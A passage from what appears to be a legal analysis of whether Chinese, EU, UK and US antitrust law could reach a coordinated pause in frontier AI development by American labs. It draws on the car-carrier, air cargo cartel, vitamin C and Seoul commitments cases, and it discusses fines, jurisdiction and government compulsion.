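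The fines totalled 407 million yuan (then about $63 million), of which the South Korean line Eukor had to pay 284 million. *Shipping companies fined for antimonopoly violations* (Lan, 2015) reports that the fines were between 4 and 9 per cent of each company's annual sales of roll-on, roll-off services related to the Chinese market. The NDRC used these sales as the basis for the fines, although it could have counted car shipping worldwide.

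The investigation's success depended on confessions. The NDRC had looked into the industry in 2012, after American, European and Japanese authorities raided shipping companies, but had found little. In August 2014, three lines reported themselves within a week of one another and handed over emails, minutes of meetings and travel records. Under the NDRC's rules, the first company to report with important evidence could escape a fine, the second could have its fine cut by at least half, and later ones by up to half. Japan's NYK paid nothing. "K" Line, also Japanese, received a reduction and paid just under 24 million yuan, according to PortNews. Two lines that had not reported themselves but gave the NDRC new information got smaller reductions.

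For AI labs, the way the case began may matter as much as the result. An investigation in Brussels or London could prompt one in Beijing, and a lab worried about fines would then have a reason to be the first to report the agreement to SAMR. That incentive is stronger for Agreement B, which might involve private correspondence about how the pause would work, than for Agreement C, which the lab's chief executive would already have announced in public.

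### The LCD panel case

In January 2013 the NDRC penalised six South Korean and Taiwanese makers of LCD panels for fixing prices between 2001 and 2006. The fines, confiscated gains and refunds to Chinese television makers came to 353 million yuan. Because the cartel ended before the Anti-Monopoly Law came into force, the NDRC used the older Price Law, which covers pricing that takes place in China and has no effects rule.

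The manufacturers had met in Taiwan and South Korea, but they sold panels to television makers on the mainland at the prices they had fixed. Applying Chinese law on the basis of those sales is close to the reasoning in *Wood Pulp*. The case was an early sign that China would act against cartels organised elsewhere, but like the shipping case it depended on sales to Chinese customers.

### SAMR and American technology companies

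SAMR took over enforcement of the Anti-Monopoly Law in 2018. Its recent actions against American technology companies have mostly concerned mergers or a company's behaviour in the Chinese market.

The best-known case concerns the chip maker Nvidia, which bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020. SAMR approved the purchase on conditions, and in December 2024 it began reviewing whether Nvidia had kept them. JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025) reports that in September 2025 SAMR made a preliminary finding against the company but left any penalty for later. Nvidia (2026) reported in its August 2026 quarterly report that US export controls had required it to offer weaker products to Chinese customers, and that SAMR's preliminary view was that Nvidia had unfairly discriminated against those customers by obeying the controls.

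SAMR opened an investigation into Qualcomm, another American chip company, on 10 October 2025 over its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli chip designer, according to California Insider. Three weeks later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including the antitrust ones. SupplyChainBrain (2025) reported that an American official said this covered Nvidia and Qualcomm, and that the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment.

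It is unclear whether China has formally closed either case. Qualcomm (2026) did not include a Chinese investigation among the legal proceedings described in its July quarterly report. But almost ten months after the White House announcement, Nvidia was still warning investors that SAMR might impose fines or restrict its business.

Some evidence supports the view that this is ordinary enforcement. Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2026) reports that SAMR reviewed 706 mergers in 2025, attached conditions to five and prohibited one. Outside mergers, it published 13 decisions, five of them about pharmaceuticals. One of the conditional approvals was for the purchase of Ansys, an American software company, by Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software. SAMR required the companies to sell two businesses and keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. It also set a condition forbidding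 a joint venture between two Chilean lithium miners to refuse, restrict or delay deliveries to Chinese customers. SAMR seems regularly concerned with protecting Chinese buyers' access to foreign supplies, whether or not the suppliers are American.

The timing of the Nvidia finding, however, suggests that it was a bargaining tool. It came while American and Chinese officials were negotiating over trade in Madrid, and analysts saw it as a way to gain leverage, according to Fortune (2025). That same month, the Financial Times reported that SAMR had dropped an investigation of Google's Android, a decision that Grabien's *China's Regulatory Recalibration* treats as a concession in the talks. The White House described China's measures against American chip makers as "retaliation", though it had an interest in describing them that way.

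SAMR may have a reasonable legal case against Nvidia and still time its announcement around trade talks. The Anti-Monopoly Law places enforcement under the leadership of the Communist Party. The deal is the best evidence of bargaining, because an authority concerned only with competition would not normally drop several unrelated cases at once in return for lower tariffs. A lab therefore can't judge its risk in China from the statute alone. SAMR could ignore a pause for months, then investigate it when relations with Washington got worse.

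### Which American labs sell in China

None of the leading American labs appears to sell its best models directly in mainland China. OpenAI and Anthropic leave the mainland off their lists of supported countries. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking Chinese traffic to its developer service, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. Google does not offer Gemini on the mainland, and China blocks X, the social network through which many people use Grok.

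Chinese law would make entry difficult even if the labs changed their policies. Rules in force since 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to control its content, and many of them must also register their models.

Google is still more exposed than OpenAI or Anthropic because it has other business in China, including advertising sales to Chinese exporters. SAMR could threaten that business if it decided that Article 2 applied, though the advertising sales don't show that a pause would restrict competition among AI models in China.

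### What effect a pause could still have there

Resale through cloud companies is probably the strongest link to the Chinese market for an agreement among American labs alone. When OpenAI cut off Chinese developers in 2024, Microsoft said eligible business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. If a similar route is open when Agreement B is triggered, Chinese businesses would lose access to the next models much as European businesses would.

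A pause might affect very few customers in China. Suppose 50 million people and businesses there pay for advanced AI models, and 100,000 of them use American models through authorised cloud services. If a quarter of those would have moved to new models during a six-month pause, the pause would affect 25,000 customers, or 0.05 per cent of the market. The labs could argue in the EU or the UK that this effect is insubstantial. In China they would have to argue that the pause doesn't restrict competition at all, which is harder if even a few customers had been choosing between American and Chinese models.

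Unauthorised access is a weaker link to the Chinese market. Some people in China use American models through virtual private networks or unofficial resellers, and a pause would affect them too. But the labs would argue that they can hardly restrict competition in a market they are trying to stay out of. Article 2 doesn't expressly require authorised sales, so SAMR could still rely on the effect on these users, though that would be odd when the Chinese government itself blocks many of the same services.

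American models could also reach China inside other companies' products. A German software company might build an assistant on a US model and sell it in Shanghai, so a pause would delay the assistant's next version. This resembles the Lenovo deals in *Intel*, where the effect reached Europe through another company's products. But companies often use local models for their Chinese products, as Apple did when it chose Alibaba as a partner for AI features on iPhones in China. The link between a pause and the Chinese market would be strong only for a product that depended on a new American model and had few Chinese competitors.

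The effect through chips is weaker still, and may even favour Chinese buyers. If labs stopped training, they might order fewer chips, which could leave more for others. But American export controls and Chinese import decisions limit what Chinese companies can buy whatever the labs do, so it would be hard to blame a pause for a shortage that the two governments had already created. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reports that in May Beijing had still not formally approved imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, although Washington had recently cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies. In August Nvidia again assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the next quarter.

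SAMR could also argue that American progress pushes Chinese labs to improve, and that those labs would put in less effort during a pause. This is somewhat plausible, because Chinese developers compete with American ones abroad and study their published work. But the effect on Chinese customers would depend on how several independent companies responded. The Chinese labs might equally speed up, since a six-month pause would give them a good chance to catch up. For the same reason, the Chinese government might welcome a pause that only American labs had to observe.

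### Agreements B and C under Chinese law

The Article 2 case against Agreement B looks weak because the labs' links with the Chinese market are small or speculative. SAMR would have a stronger case if the labs let cloud companies resell their models in China. The case would also be stronger if the labs agreed to withhold new models from Chinese customers, because Article 17 separately bans joint boycotts.

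Making the pledge at a summit, as in Agreement C, does not in itself strengthen the link with China. The link would be much stronger if a Chinese lab such as DeepSeek or Moonshot also signed. That lab would stop training and releasing models in China, where it has many customers, and SAMR could reach it without the effects rule. The American labs would then be parties to an agreement that clearly restricted competition in China, even if they sold nothing there.

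This is a problem for safety, because a pause that includes Chinese labs would do more to reduce a worldwide danger. But Chinese labs would probably need Beijing's approval to join, and if the government wanted them to, it could protect the pledge by regulation under Article 20. If it welcomed the pledge without issuing a regulation, SAMR would have a political reason to leave the labs alone but no legal duty to do so.

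Companies that organise a restrictive agreement or give substantive help in making it can also be liable, even if they are not parties to it, according to Slaughter and May. A government hosting the summit is unlikely to count as a company, but an industry body that drafted the pledge might. In 2025 the authorities in Tianjin fined an individual 5 million yuan (about $0.7 million) for organising a cartel among four makers of pharmaceutical ingredients, according to Gibson Dunn.

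### How large a fine could be

Before the trigger, the financial risk is small. Under Article 56, SAMR can fine each company at most 3 million yuan (about $420,000) for an agreement that nobody has carried out. It can multiply that fine by up to five in extremely serious cases, but a frontier lab could still easily pay it.

Once the pause begins, the normal fine is 1 to 10 per cent of the previous year's turnover, but the article does not specify whether that means Chinese or worldwide turnover. If SAMR followed the car-carrier decision and counted only Chinese sales, a lab with no sales there would probably fall under the rule for companies without turnover, which caps the fine at 5 million yuan. If it counted worldwide sales, a lab with revenue of $50 billion would face a fine of at least $500 million. SAMR would have trouble collecting that fine from a lab with no assets in China, though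 less trouble collecting it from Google.

The chief executives who make the pledge in Agreement C could also face personal fines of up to 1 million yuan each. The authorities in Shanghai first used this power in March 2025, when they fined a pharmaceutical executive 500,000 yuan over an agreement among three companies.

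## Air cargo: services sold abroad and instructions from foreign regulators

In a case about an air cargo cartel, the EU courts gave their fullest account of how the qualified-effects test applies to agreements between rivals. The airlines sold much of their cargo space outside Europe, and some said that foreign regulators had made them coordinate. The case therefore bears on whether AI labs could avoid Article 101 by selling only to customers abroad, and whether a government's instruction would excuse a pause.

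### The surcharge cartel

Airlines sell cargo space mainly to freight forwarders, who arrange transport for shippers, the companies whose goods are being moved. The forwarder pays a negotiated rate per kilogram plus surcharges. Between December 1999 and February 2006, a group of airlines coordinated their fuel surcharge and the security surcharge they introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also jointly refused to pay forwarders commission on the surcharges, which stopped forwarders from negotiating part of the money back.

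The General Court's (2022) judgment on Cathay Pacific describes a worldwide network of contacts, mostly between two airlines at a time. Often the leading airline in a country announced a change and the others followed. Some of those involved could see the legal risk. According to the court's judgment on the Scandinavian airline SAS, head office encouraged the Helsinki office to answer forwarders' complaints without mentioning other carriers, "as this can be a problem with anti-trust watching authorities".

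Lufthansa reported the cartel in December 2005 and escaped a fine. In November 2010 the Commission fined the other airlines about €790 million. The General Court annulled that decision in 2015, wholly or partly, for the airlines that had challenged it, because the Commission's reasoning described a single worldwide infringement by all the airlines but its formal findings listed different airlines for different groups of routes. In March 2017 the European Commission (2017) adopted a corrected decision against 11 cargo carriers, with fines of about €776 million.

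The airlines went back to court, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Cartel on the airfreight market* (2022) lists the results of 13 judgments given in March 2022. Air France-KLM, Cargolux, Martinair and Singapore Airlines won no reduction. British Airways' fine fell from €104 million to €84.5 million. Cathay Pacific's fell from €57.1 million to €47.1 million because the Commission had acted too late over routes within Europe and between the EU and Switzerland. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Airfreight cartel* (2026) reports that in February 2026, more than 20 years after Lufthansa's report, the highest court dismissed all the appeals except that of SAS, which partly succeeded in challenging its fine.

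### How a sale in Hong Kong affected Europe

The jurisdiction dispute concerned flights into Europe. Nearly all the forwarders who bought space on these flights were based where the cargo started, so an airline carrying goods from Hong Kong to Frankfurt usually made its sale in Hong Kong. The *Wood Pulp* reasoning, which relied on sales to buyers in Europe, did not clearly apply.

The Commission argued that the airlines had still implemented the cartel in Europe because they performed part of each flight there, and it also relied on qualified effects. The General Court upheld jurisdiction on effects alone, since either test is enough. It therefore remains open whether performing a service in Europe for a foreign buyer counts as implementation. This could matter to a lab that runs models in an Irish data centre for American customers.

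The cartel affected Europe by making imported goods more expensive. Higher surcharges raised the total price of a flight, and forwarders passed the increase on to shippers, many of whom were probably in Europe. Cathay objected that competition was affected only in the places where forwarders bought the flights. The General Court answered that the effects may occur in a different market from the one the cartel controls.

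The court found the effect foreseeable because experience shows that price fixing raises prices, and because a forwarder whose cost per shipment rises will normally charge more. Cathay argued that higher surcharges might have led to lower basic rates, leaving the total unchanged, which economists call a "waterbed effect". The court expected Cathay to show that this was likely. Cathay's 48-page economic report did not help, partly because the airline never identified the passages it relied on.

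Immediacy depended on whether forwarders broke the link between the cartel and European importers, since the forwarders set their own prices and had no part in the cartel. The court held that an independent company does not break the link if it reacts as companies in a normal market do.

The effect was also substantial. The coordination was worldwide, and on flights into the EU it continued for 21 months after the Commission gained power over those routes. The airlines had 34 per cent of the world market, and Cathay alone earned more than €270 million on flights into Europe in 2005.

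Lufthansa challenged this chain on appeal, although it had no fine to reduce. It argued that a mere "knock-on effect" was insufficient and that the fuel surcharge was only about 10 per cent of what forwarders paid. The Court of Justice held in its *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 26 February 2026* (2026) that the lower court did not have to check how much of the increase forwarders and shippers had passed on. As in *Intel*, probable effects were enough. The judges also said that proving jurisdiction requires different evidence from proving that an agreement restricts competition by effect. To establish jurisdiction, the Commission does not need the same detailed analysis of the market and of what would have happened without the agreement.

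Blackstone Chambers, whose barrister Tom Coates represented British Airways, says the ruling sets a "low bar" for jurisdiction. That description seems fair. The ruling also settles that the qualified-effects test applies to agreements under Article 101, which *Intel* had left slightly uncertain. It gives more support to Hua and Belfield's argument about knock-on effects from an agreement between US labs, because a knock-on effect can be enough for jurisdiction if it is substantial and each step leading to it is what one would expect in a normal market.

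Cathay also raised the problem of several authorities punishing the same conduct, an issue the Court had not separately addressed in *Intel*, and pointed to a South Korean decision about flights from Korea to Europe. The General Court held that the EU rule against double punishment does not apply between the Commission and authorities outside the EU, because each protects competition in its own territory. Comity does not oblige the Commission to consider foreign penalties either. The Commission had halved the basic amount of the fines for routes between Europe and non-European countries other than Switzerland, because part of the service and probably part of the harm were elsewhere. Labs that paused worldwide might receive a similar discount, but they could not rely on a fine outside the EU to prevent one within it.

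### Why the worldwide scope mattered

The General Court's second reason for jurisdiction was that the cartel as a whole had qualified effects in Europe. The airlines needed to apply the surcharges everywhere because cargo can tolerate more stops than passengers can, so forwarders could have rerouted goods through any airport where flights were free of the surcharge. As in *Intel*, the court let the Commission assess the whole plan together.

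A pause would need wide coverage for much the same reason. If the labs withheld a new model in America but sold it in Europe, an American company could use it through a European subsidiary, and the danger that led to the pause would remain. The need for wide coverage would help the Commission argue that it may assess Agreement B as a whole.

But in Lufthansa's appeal, the Court of Justice did not decide how far this reasoning extends. It held that the effects of coordination on flights into Europe were enough by themselves, so it did not need the second reason and did not rule on Lufthansa's objections. Lufthansa had argued that *Intel* concerned one dominant company's strategy, and that authorities should not use the same approach to combine agreements among many companies. That argument has some force when the agreements have different members or purposes, but it is weaker for Agreement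 B, which is a single contract.

### AI models inside other companies' products

In the hypothetical agreements, the four labs sell directly to Europeans, so the Commission would not need to rely on costs being passed on to them through other companies. The air cargo rulings matter more if a lab leaves the European market, perhaps to avoid this problem, while its American customers continue to sell there.

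Suppose a Texas software company pays the labs for access to their models and sells a medical records assistant to European hospitals. A hospital pays €100 a month for each user, of which €40 covers the model. If the labs jointly raised their prices by 20 per cent and the software company passed on the whole increase, the hospital would pay €8 more. The software company is in the forwarder's position, and the labs could foresee that it would probably raise its price. If the model accounted for only €2 of the €100, the hospital would pay 40 cents more, and the labs could more easily argue that the effect was insubstantial.

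A pause would pass on lower quality rather than higher prices, because the assistant would keep running on the old model for up to six months longer. The courts could rely on long experience that price fixing raises prices, but there is much less experience of suppliers withholding a better AI model. The Commission would have to show that the software company would probably have adopted the new model and offered it to European hospitals. A signed order or a public launch date would help show this, but the effect would be more speculative if the company had not yet tested the model.

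The Commission would also have to show that the products were likely to reach Europe. Cathay relied on *InnoLux*, a 2014 ruling on which of a component cartel's sales count towards a fine. The General Court considered the link with Europe too weak when the cartel sold components to independent companies abroad, which built them into products later sold in Europe. In Cathay's case, the General Court distinguished *InnoLux* because nothing had shown that those products were intended for Europe from the start, whereas a forwarder buys space on a flight to Europe to deliver goods there.

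A company that builds an AI assistant for German tax advisers resembles a freight forwarder, because its product has an obvious destination. A company that uses a model to write advertisements for customers everywhere is more like the buyer of a component. Even for the second company, *Intel* suggests that known plans to sell in Europe could be enough for jurisdiction. *InnoLux* might help the labs more on the size of the fine than on jurisdiction.

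### The EU rule on state compulsion

Several airlines said that Article 101 could not apply to some of their contacts because foreign governments had required those contacts. Under the EU rule, which comes mainly from *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), Article 101 covers only what companies do on their own initiative. It does not apply if the law requires the anticompetitive conduct, or if the law itself removes any possibility of competition. If the law leaves some room for competition, Article 101 applies to agreements between companies that restrict it further.

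*CIF* (2003), a case on a consortium of Italian match manufacturers, deals with national laws that conflict with EU competition rules. A national competition authority must refuse to apply such a law. It can't penalise companies for what the law previously required, but it can penalise them if they continue after its decision not to apply the law becomes final. If the law only encouraged the conduct or made it easier, the authority can penalise past conduct too, but it must take the law into account when setting the penalty.

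Companies can sometimes rely on the defence without a binding law. The General Court says they must then show that the authorities imposed the conduct through "irresistible pressures", such as a threat of measures that would cause the companies substantial losses. Government permission or encouragement is not enough. The companies must provide objective, relevant and consistent evidence of the pressure.

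### What the airlines had to prove

Cathay's strongest evidence came from Hong Kong. Airlines there needed the Civil Aviation Department's approval to impose a surcharge, and they applied together through a committee that Cathay chaired. Cathay produced an opinion from an expert in Hong Kong law and several official letters. In one letter, sent to the Commission's president in September 2009, the department said it had required participating airlines to agree on the details of their joint applications, including the amount of the surcharge.

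Even this failed, because the letter concerned fuel surcharges tied to a fuel price index. The General Court accepted that the department would not consider individual applications for such surcharges, but found no proof that an airline could not apply alone for a fixed amount. Cathay said this was unrealistic because an airline had to apply 90 days in advance for an approval that lasted only two months, while fuel prices kept changing. The court replied that the option still existed, even if it was less practical. Cathay also said that the department had accepted individual applications only after the cartel ended, but the court disregarded the supporting document because Cathay had not properly explained it.

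This standard is severe because a surcharge set months ahead is a poor substitute for one that follows the price of fuel, and an airline has little commercial choice if a regulator refuses to allow the latter. But the court's approach follows from the test in *Ladbroke Racing*, which is whether any competition remained possible. Cathay's case was much weaker on the security surcharge, where it relied on a 1996 letter that, in Cathay's own words, showed a "lack of enthusiasm" for individual applications.

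Cathay's argument about Japan failed because the clause on agreeing fares and charges in Japan's aviation agreement with Hong Kong covered only the airlines that governments had chosen for specific routes. Even if the clause was binding, it could not justify general discussions among many airlines. The Commission rejected similar claims about India and Singapore, and Cathay gave the court no good reason to disagree. Singapore Airlines lost its own case entirely, so any argument it made about foreign regulators did not reduce its €74.8 million fine.

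The Commission did not rely on contacts in Dubai because a letter from the civil aviation authority there showed that airlines had to coordinate their prices. Cathay complained of unequal treatment, but the General Court said the situations were not comparable because Cathay had failed to prove a similar requirement in Hong Kong. The success of the defence can therefore depend on the exact terms of a government's instruction.

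The Commission did reduce the fines by 15 per cent because some foreign regulatory systems had encouraged the cartel. The labs in Agreement C could ask for similar treatment, since governments would invite and welcome their pledge. A 15 per cent reduction would cut a €400 million fine by €60 million. But the labs would still have broken the law, and customers could still sue them for damages.

### When the order comes from outside the EU

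The General Court said that the compulsion defence also covers laws of countries outside the EU. It reasoned that the defence depends on companies having no choice, so it doesn't matter that Hong Kong has no duty to follow EU law. Cathay had wanted broader protection, based on comity and respect for foreign sovereignty. The court saw no need for it, since a company compelled by foreign law already falls outside Article 101.

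This is encouraging for labs that receive a binding American order, but Cathay lost on the facts, so the judgment is not an example of a foreign order protecting a company from liability. The Commission itself chose the result for Dubai. The 2026 rulings add little on compulsion, since Lufthansa's appeal concerned only jurisdiction and the Court of Justice of the European Union does not list compulsion among the main issues in the other appeals.

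It is also unclear how *CIF* would apply to a foreign law. An Italian authority can set aside an Italian law that conflicts with EU competition rules, and companies must then change their conduct. Neither it nor the Commission can set aside an Act of Congress. If Congress ordered the labs to stop training new models indefinitely, *Ladbroke Racing* suggests that the order would protect the labs for as long as it lasted, even if Europeans suffered most. A court might hesitate to accept that result if a foreign government had ordered a cartel specifically to exploit European buyers, but the reasoning in Cathay's case contains no obvious exception for this.

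An order might cover less than the labs' agreement. Suppose the US government ordered all four labs to stop training more capable models, but the order did not cover models they had already finished. The order would protect the halt in training, but an agreement not to release the finished models in Europe would be the labs' own choice. If the order applied for three months and the labs agreed on six, the extra three months would probably be their own choice too.

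The outcome is less clear if the government requires the labs to agree on a pause but lets them choose its trigger and length. Hong Kong's letter described a similar arrangement, in which the airlines had to agree on the details themselves. The General Court did not have to decide whether this would have been compulsion, because it found that the airlines might have been able to apply individually. The labs would be at less legal risk if the government set the terms and ordered each lab separately to follow them.

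Informal pressure would be the hardest to prove. If officials privately threatened to cancel contracts worth $3 billion a year unless the labs paused together, a lab with revenue of $10 billion might reasonably call that irresistible, but a lab with $100 billion would have a weaker argument. Either would need good evidence, preferably from the time of the threat. The Commission refused to consider Hong Kong's 2009 letter because the department wrote it after the events, and the court did not decide whether that refusal was right. The court did hold that the Commission has no duty to ask a foreign government what it required, so a lab could not count on the Commission to check with the US government.

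## Vitamin C: cartels ordered or encouraged by a government

Cathay Pacific could not prove that Hong Kong had forced airlines to coordinate their surcharges. Chinese vitamin C exporters had stronger support in American litigation, because their government told the court that it had required them to fix prices. They still lost at trial, but won in 2021, sixteen years after the case began, on grounds of comity rather than compulsion.

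### The exporters and the ministry

American buyers brought the case in 2005, alleging that Chinese companies had used a Chinese trade association to agree the price and quantity of their vitamin C exports to the United States. At the time, Chinese sellers supplied roughly 80 per cent of the world's vitamin C (Clarke, 2018, *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co*).

The companies did not deny coordinating, but asked the court to dismiss the case on three grounds. The first, foreign sovereign compulsion, excuses a firm if a foreign government forced it to break American law. The second, the act of state doctrine, stops American courts from declaring a foreign government's official acts invalid. The third was comity. China's Ministry of Commerce filed a brief supporting all three arguments, in which it asserted that it had ordered the cartel.

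In 2008 the trial court refused to dismiss the case because some evidence suggested that the companies had coordinated voluntarily. The ministry weakened the companies' defence by telling the World Trade Organization (WTO) that it had stopped managing vitamin C exports at the end of 2001, and by refusing to let any of its officials testify. Clarke, who filed a brief on the buyers' side, accepts that the ministry may have been more truthful with the court than with the WTO.

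The companies' expert on Chinese law argued that officials could bind a company they had authority over through an oral instruction, even a telephone call, so formal documents were the wrong place to look for compulsion. If that was right, the exporters could have been compelled with almost nothing on paper to prove it. An AI lab that paused after a call from the White House would have the same difficulty proving compulsion.

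A jury found Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical and its parent company liable. Trebling and adjustments raised the actual damages of $54 million to about $147 million, and the court permanently barred the two companies from further violations.

### How much weight a government's word deserves

The Second Circuit reversed in 2016. It held that when a foreign government takes part in an American case and gives a reasonable account of its own law, the court must accept that account. Under that rule, the trial court should have accepted the ministry's account and dismissed the case years earlier.

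The Supreme Court disagreed in June 2018, by nine votes to none according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*. The Court held that American courts owe a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but do not have to treat it as conclusive. At the hearing, the ministry's lawyer could not name any country whose courts treat such statements as conclusive. The United States does not expect foreign courts to treat its own statements that way either.

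The justices said the weight of such a statement depends on how clear, thorough and well supported it is, its context and purpose, the transparency of the country's legal system, the authority of whoever makes it, and whether it is consistent with what the government said before.

European judges do not have to follow this list, but it is a sensible guide to what labs would need. Suppose the Commission investigated Agreement C and a US official wrote to say that the US government had required the pause. The letter would be strong evidence if it enclosed a public order issued before the pledge by an agency with the power to do so. If the official relied only on memories of private talks, the Commission could point to President Trump's public opposition to AI regulation in September 2026 and ask when the policy had changed.

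### Compulsion and true conflict

The 2018 ruling settled how a court should determine what Chinese law required, but not what would follow if it required price fixing. American law has two main answers to that question, with different requirements.

Under the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential summary of American law, a firm can use the compulsion defence only if it faced severe sanctions under foreign law and acted in good faith to avoid the conflict with American law. In the leading Supreme Court case, from 1958, a Swiss company could not hand over bank records without risking prosecution in Switzerland. The Court ruled that the company should not lose its whole lawsuit for withholding them, because it had made serious efforts to comply.

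Comity depends on whether there is a "true conflict" between the two countries' laws. That phrase became central in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), where the plaintiffs alleged that London reinsurers had conspired to limit what American insurers could offer, leaving pollution cover almost unavailable to most business buyers in California. The reinsurers conceded that American law could apply to them but asked the courts not to apply it, out of comity.

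The appeals court had seen a significant conflict with English law and policy, but thought the reinsurers' purpose and the size of the effect in America outweighed it. Justice David Souter (1993), writing for the majority, found no conflict to weigh, because the reinsurers could obey both countries' laws. Even a strong British policy of encouraging the conduct would not have created a conflict.

Souter cited a 1962 case in which Canada's wartime government had made a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide its exclusive buyer of vanadium, a metal used in steel. The appointment did not protect the company from a rival supplier's lawsuit, because nothing showed that Canada had told it to shut the rival out. A lab that runs a safety scheme on a government's behalf might likewise be unprotected if it shuts out a rival without being told to.

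Four justices dissented in *Hartford Fire*. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a court should first ask whether applying American law to the foreign conduct is reasonable, and only then whether a firm could obey both laws. His approach would have given real weight to a foreign government's policy even without an order, while the majority's gives it almost none in court. In their 2017 guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC repeat that there is no conflict where foreign law is neutral. But when deciding whether to bring a case, they also consider how far a foreign government encouraged the conduct or left firms free to choose.

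A firm may be able to show a true conflict without proving compulsion. Suppose a British regulation required labs in London to coordinate a pause, with a maximum fine of £10,000 for refusing. A lab could not obey both the regulation and an American ban on coordination, so the laws conflict. But a lab with billions in revenue might fail to prove compulsion, because a £10,000 fine is not a severe sanction for a company that size.

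### The 2021 dismissal

When the vitamin C case returned to the Second Circuit, that difference probably helped the exporters. In August 2021 the court again ordered dismissal on comity grounds. It took the Chinese rules "at face value", found that they required what American law forbade, and did not ask what would have happened to a company that refused. It then weighed five factors:

- the companies' nationality and the place of the conduct, which favoured dismissal
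- the effectiveness of enforcement and other remedies, which favoured neither side
- the foreseeable harm to American commerce, which favoured the buyers
- reciprocity, which the court thought weighed heavily for dismissal, because the United States would expect Chinese courts to excuse an American exporter that its own law had forced to fix prices
- foreign relations, which also favoured dismissal, because the case had already offended China

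Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Petition Challenges Second Circuit’s Comity Abstention Doctrine* (2022) argues that this test almost always favours dismissal when a government has ordered a cartel and complained about the lawsuit. It also notes that in 2004 the Supreme Court rejected case-by-case balancing in antitrust as "too complex to prove workable". Its author, like Clarke, had filed a brief in the case urging the Supreme Court to take up the comity question.

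Much of this criticism is persuasive, not least because judges are poorly placed to estimate how displeased a foreign government is. The compulsion defence already addresses the exporters' better argument, that a company should not have to choose which of two governments to disobey. Its requirement of a severe sanction helps show whether the company really faced that choice.

The buyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case again, but it refused on 3 October 2022, as SCOTUSblog reports, so the dismissal stands. By refusing, the Court did not endorse the reasoning behind the dismissal, and American appeals courts disagree about whether to balance interests in this way.

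AI labs could not expect the same treatment in Europe. The courts there gave comity little weight in *Wood Pulp* and did not balance Hong Kong's interests against the EU's in Cathay's case.

### The Seoul commitments

Governments have already helped rival AI developers make a common promise. On 21 May 2024, at a summit co-hosted by South Korea and the UK, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Mistral from France; Naver and Samsung from South Korea; two organisations from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China.

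Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its most capable models and which risks it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but noted that they were voluntary and said regulation would have to accompany them.

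The promise not to develop a model looks like an output restriction among competitors, but each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from others, including its home government where appropriate. Suppose Anthropic decided that a model's ability to help build biological weapons was intolerable and stopped work on it. The promise would not require OpenAI to stop as well, or even to set the same threshold. Under Agreement C, by contrast, one lab's test result stops all four. A competition authority could still examine whether the companies had privately agreed on their thresholds, but the published commitments alone leave them considerable freedom to compete.

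Zhipu's signature gives SAMR a territorial link, but the Seoul promise restricts so little that SAMR would have trouble showing any harm to competition.

On the summit's last day, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, also said they aimed to develop common thresholds before the next summit, in France, according to the law firm Freshfields. Under competition law, how companies came to adopt such thresholds would matter more than who wrote them. A lab that stopped at a threshold because its government required it by law would simply be obeying the law, whereas labs that promised one another to stop there would have moved much closer to Agreement C.

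The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined the Seoul commitments by 7 February 2025. The Paris summit that month did not make them binding. It ended with a general declaration on AI that the United States and the UK declined to sign. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 was also voluntary.

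### A ladder of government involvement

Government involvement can fall anywhere between hosting a summit and passing a law. The table lists the possibilities from the weakest involvement to the strongest. In the entries for the EU, the UK and China, the government acting is that of the United States. In the US entries it is a foreign government, because American courts apply separate rules to their own government's orders.

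| Government's role | EU | UK | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invites labs to make a pledge | No defence | No defence | No defence | No defence |
| Publicly welcomes the pledge | No defence, perhaps a lower fine | No defence | No defence | No defence, but prosecutors may consider it |
| Brokers the text | No defence, perhaps a lower fine | No defence | No defence | No defence, but prosecutors may consider it |
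| Threatens regulation or other measures | Only if the labs prove irresistible pressure | Probably as in the EU | Doubtful | Only if the sanctions threatened under its law are severe |
| Makes the pause a condition of a licence | Yes, if the condition leaves no room to compete | Probably as in the EU | Doubtful | Probably, if losing the licence is a severe sanction |
| Issues a binding order | Yes, for what the order requires | Probably, for what the order requires | Doubtful | Yes, with severe sanctions and good faith |

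Governments publicly invite and welcome the pledge in Agreement C but do not require it. Government involvement was slightly greater in the Seoul commitments. The UK government said that it and South Korea had "secured" them, and the Korean minister described the companies as working in collaboration with both governments, which is close to brokering the text. This greater involvement would not help the Seoul signatories in court, but they are less likely to need a defence than the parties to Agreement C.

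A threat to regulate does not always give labs a good argument that they were forced to agree. Suppose Washington tells them to agree on a six-month pause or face a law imposing one. A lab that refuses would be no worse off under the law, so the pressure is hardly irresistible. If the threatened law would stop development for two years, refusing could delay the lab by an extra 18 months, and its argument would be much stronger. It would still have to show that the threat was credible, which may be difficult if the president needs Congress to pass the law.

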